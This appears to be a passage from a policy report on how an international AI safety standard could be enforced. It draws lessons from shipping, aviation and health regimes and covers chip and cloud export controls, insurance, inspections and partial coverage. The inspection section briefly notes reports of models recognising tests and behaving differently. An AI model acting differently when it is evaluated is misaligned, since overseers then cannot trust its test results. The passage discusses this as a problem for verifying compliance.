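A government with a large enough market can restrict who sells there. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. Ports similarly detain ships until their owners fix faults, though Italy's order concerned privacy rather than safety. The same authority ordered a block on the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, but Italians could still download DeepSeek's published model and run it themselves.

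Restricting access to a market can also deprive people there of useful products. Meta held back some of its models from Europe in 2024, blaming uncertain regulation. The developer's home government might also retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over shipping emissions.

The United States controls most of the leading AI chip designs, and Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential steps in making the chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to protect its military and technological lead. No government has used its control over chips to enforce a shared safety standard.

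The restrictions barred Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but the companies could apparently rent time on them in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. Restrictions also invite countermeasures. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the latest American rule, and the commerce ministry threatened to respond, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Over time, the controls also give China more reason to build its own chips.

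The biggest weakness of chip controls as a way to enforce an international standard is that the United States could use them against almost any country that refused the standard, but the other suppliers would find it very hard to use them against the United States.

The largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American. The US Commerce Department's export control agency extended its chip rules to cloud services in November 2026 so that Chinese companies could not get around them through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The data centre's owner may also need permission to start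 renting to such a customer later, even if it already has the chips.

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training used 40 percent of that capacity, 750 chips would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold above which MIRI's draft bans training. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in just over a year. The rule therefore applies at about the scale that AI safety proposals would regulate. With the same customer checks, governments could require cloud companies to rent large amounts of computing only to developers whose country applies a safety standard.

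The legal basis for such a rule is insecure even in the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Governments that see American companies exempted and their foreign rivals restricted may buy chips and cloud services elsewhere.

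**Insurance.** Private insurers control this one. Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have a certificate of insurance against spills, which ports check. No treaty requires anything similar for AI, and some American insurers sought permission in 2025 to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Insurers also have little experience of AI disasters on which to base prices, and the largest developers might bear the risk themselves.

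Shipping also shows that restricting insurance can backfire. After Western governments restricted insurance for Russian oil cargoes in December 2022, Russia moved much of the trade to ageing tankers with obscure insurers, which left coastal states less protected than before.

### Could inspectors check compliance?

Checking a country's regulator would be the easiest part, because an international AI body could review its laws, staff and records much as the FAA does for foreign aviation regulators.

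Inspectors could also count hardware. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips are being used for, since a company could split a training run between several sites or present it as ordinary customer traffic.

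Safety tests would be the hardest to check. An inspector can see whether a lifeboat launches, but the result of a test for dangerous knowledge depends on how skilfully the tester questions the model. Developers can also change a model after it passes, and some have reported that their models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. As with oil pollution from tankers, an AI standard would probably get better compliance if it regulated things inspectors can verify, such as chips, training records and security around model weights, and relied less on a model's behaviour.

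Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other's inspectors examine its best models. Using private auditors, as in the White House accord, would be less sensitive, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may get a lenient one. Shipping has the same problem with classification societies, private bodies that shipowners pay to certify their ships.

### Is a partial standard worth having?

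Supporters can reply that a standard covering some developers is better than none. As an invented example, suppose each of four developers independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. A safety standard halves that chance for any developer it covers.

| Situation | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| No standard | 7.8 percent |
| Standard covers all four | 3.9 percent |
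| Standard covers two, and the others stay at 2 percent | 5.9 percent |
| Standard covers two, and the others rise to 3 percent | 7.8 percent |

Covering half the developers gives about half the benefit, as long as the others don't become more dangerous. If the uncovered developers hurry to exploit their rivals' delays, or take over the riskiest projects, the benefit can disappear.

At these agencies, partial coverage has worked mostly where the absent states were small. The MARPOL parties that never joined its air pollution annex have few ships, so their absence matters little. ICAO's offsetting scheme lost much more coverage when China, India, Russia and Brazil stayed out. An AI standard without the United States would be more like the offsetting scheme and could easily cover less than half of the world's AI computing.

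### Does it help to know who has refused?

A government that objects in writing tells everyone which rule its companies may not be following. Other countries can then test those companies' models or keep them out of their markets. A government that ignores a rule without objecting gives no such warning, and this is common at all three agencies.

But knowing that a state has refused a standard only helps if others respond. In aviation, other countries can turn away an aircraft that falls short of an airworthiness standard. When the United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, other governments knew its position within weeks, but the Regulations gave them no way to respond.

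The leading AI states also have enough lawyers and technical staff to read every amendment, so their silence would not mean they had overlooked one. The greater danger is that a government accepts a standard for appearances and then doesn't enforce it. The travel restrictions of early 2020 showed how easily governments can neglect even a simple duty they have accepted.

### Would companies comply anyway?

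Companies may follow a standard to sell abroad, whatever their government decides. Shipping is the best evidence for this, because owners must meet MARPOL's rules in foreign ports even if their flag state never joined. AI companies have some of the same incentives. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code on complying with the AI Act in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has tested a model for European customers has also paid for most of the testing it would need for customers elsewhere.

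Access to foreign markets matters less to some AI developers than to shipowners. Few large ships can operate profitably without calling at foreign ports, but an American or Chinese developer has a huge market at home. It could also keep its most capable model for internal use, where foreign customers have no influence.

Pressure from foreign markets can also make powerful governments fight a rule harder, as the United States did with the Net-Zero Framework. The more an AI standard constrained companies whose governments had refused it, the more reason those governments would have to block it before adoption.

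### Starting with a small club

Some successful arrangements began small. The Paris MoU on port inspection and the 1958 vehicle agreement both started with a group of European countries and grew because outsiders wanted access to the founders' busy ports and large car market.

A club for AI could begin with the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. They could agree on an opt-out procedure fairly quickly and make compliance a condition of selling in their combined market. But most of the developers they regulated would be foreign, and the club would have to withstand American pressure of the kind that helped postpone the Net-Zero Framework twice.

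The United States already leads its own club, Pax Silica, which concentrates on protecting technology and securing supplies. The United States and nine partners, including India, Japan, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on technology and supply chains on 15 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The group's founding *Pax Silica Declaration* calls trustworthy AI essential to the members' security but is not a safety standard. If the group adopted one, China would probably see it as an extension of the chip controls.

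An agreement between only the United States and China would cover most frontier AI development. Neither could outvote the other, so each would keep its veto. Counting silence as acceptance could still save time, as it did at the IMO. The two governments could agree, for example, that an update to a shared test takes effect after 90 days unless either objects. They would have to concede much less than under majority voting, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already has a similar rule for technical changes.
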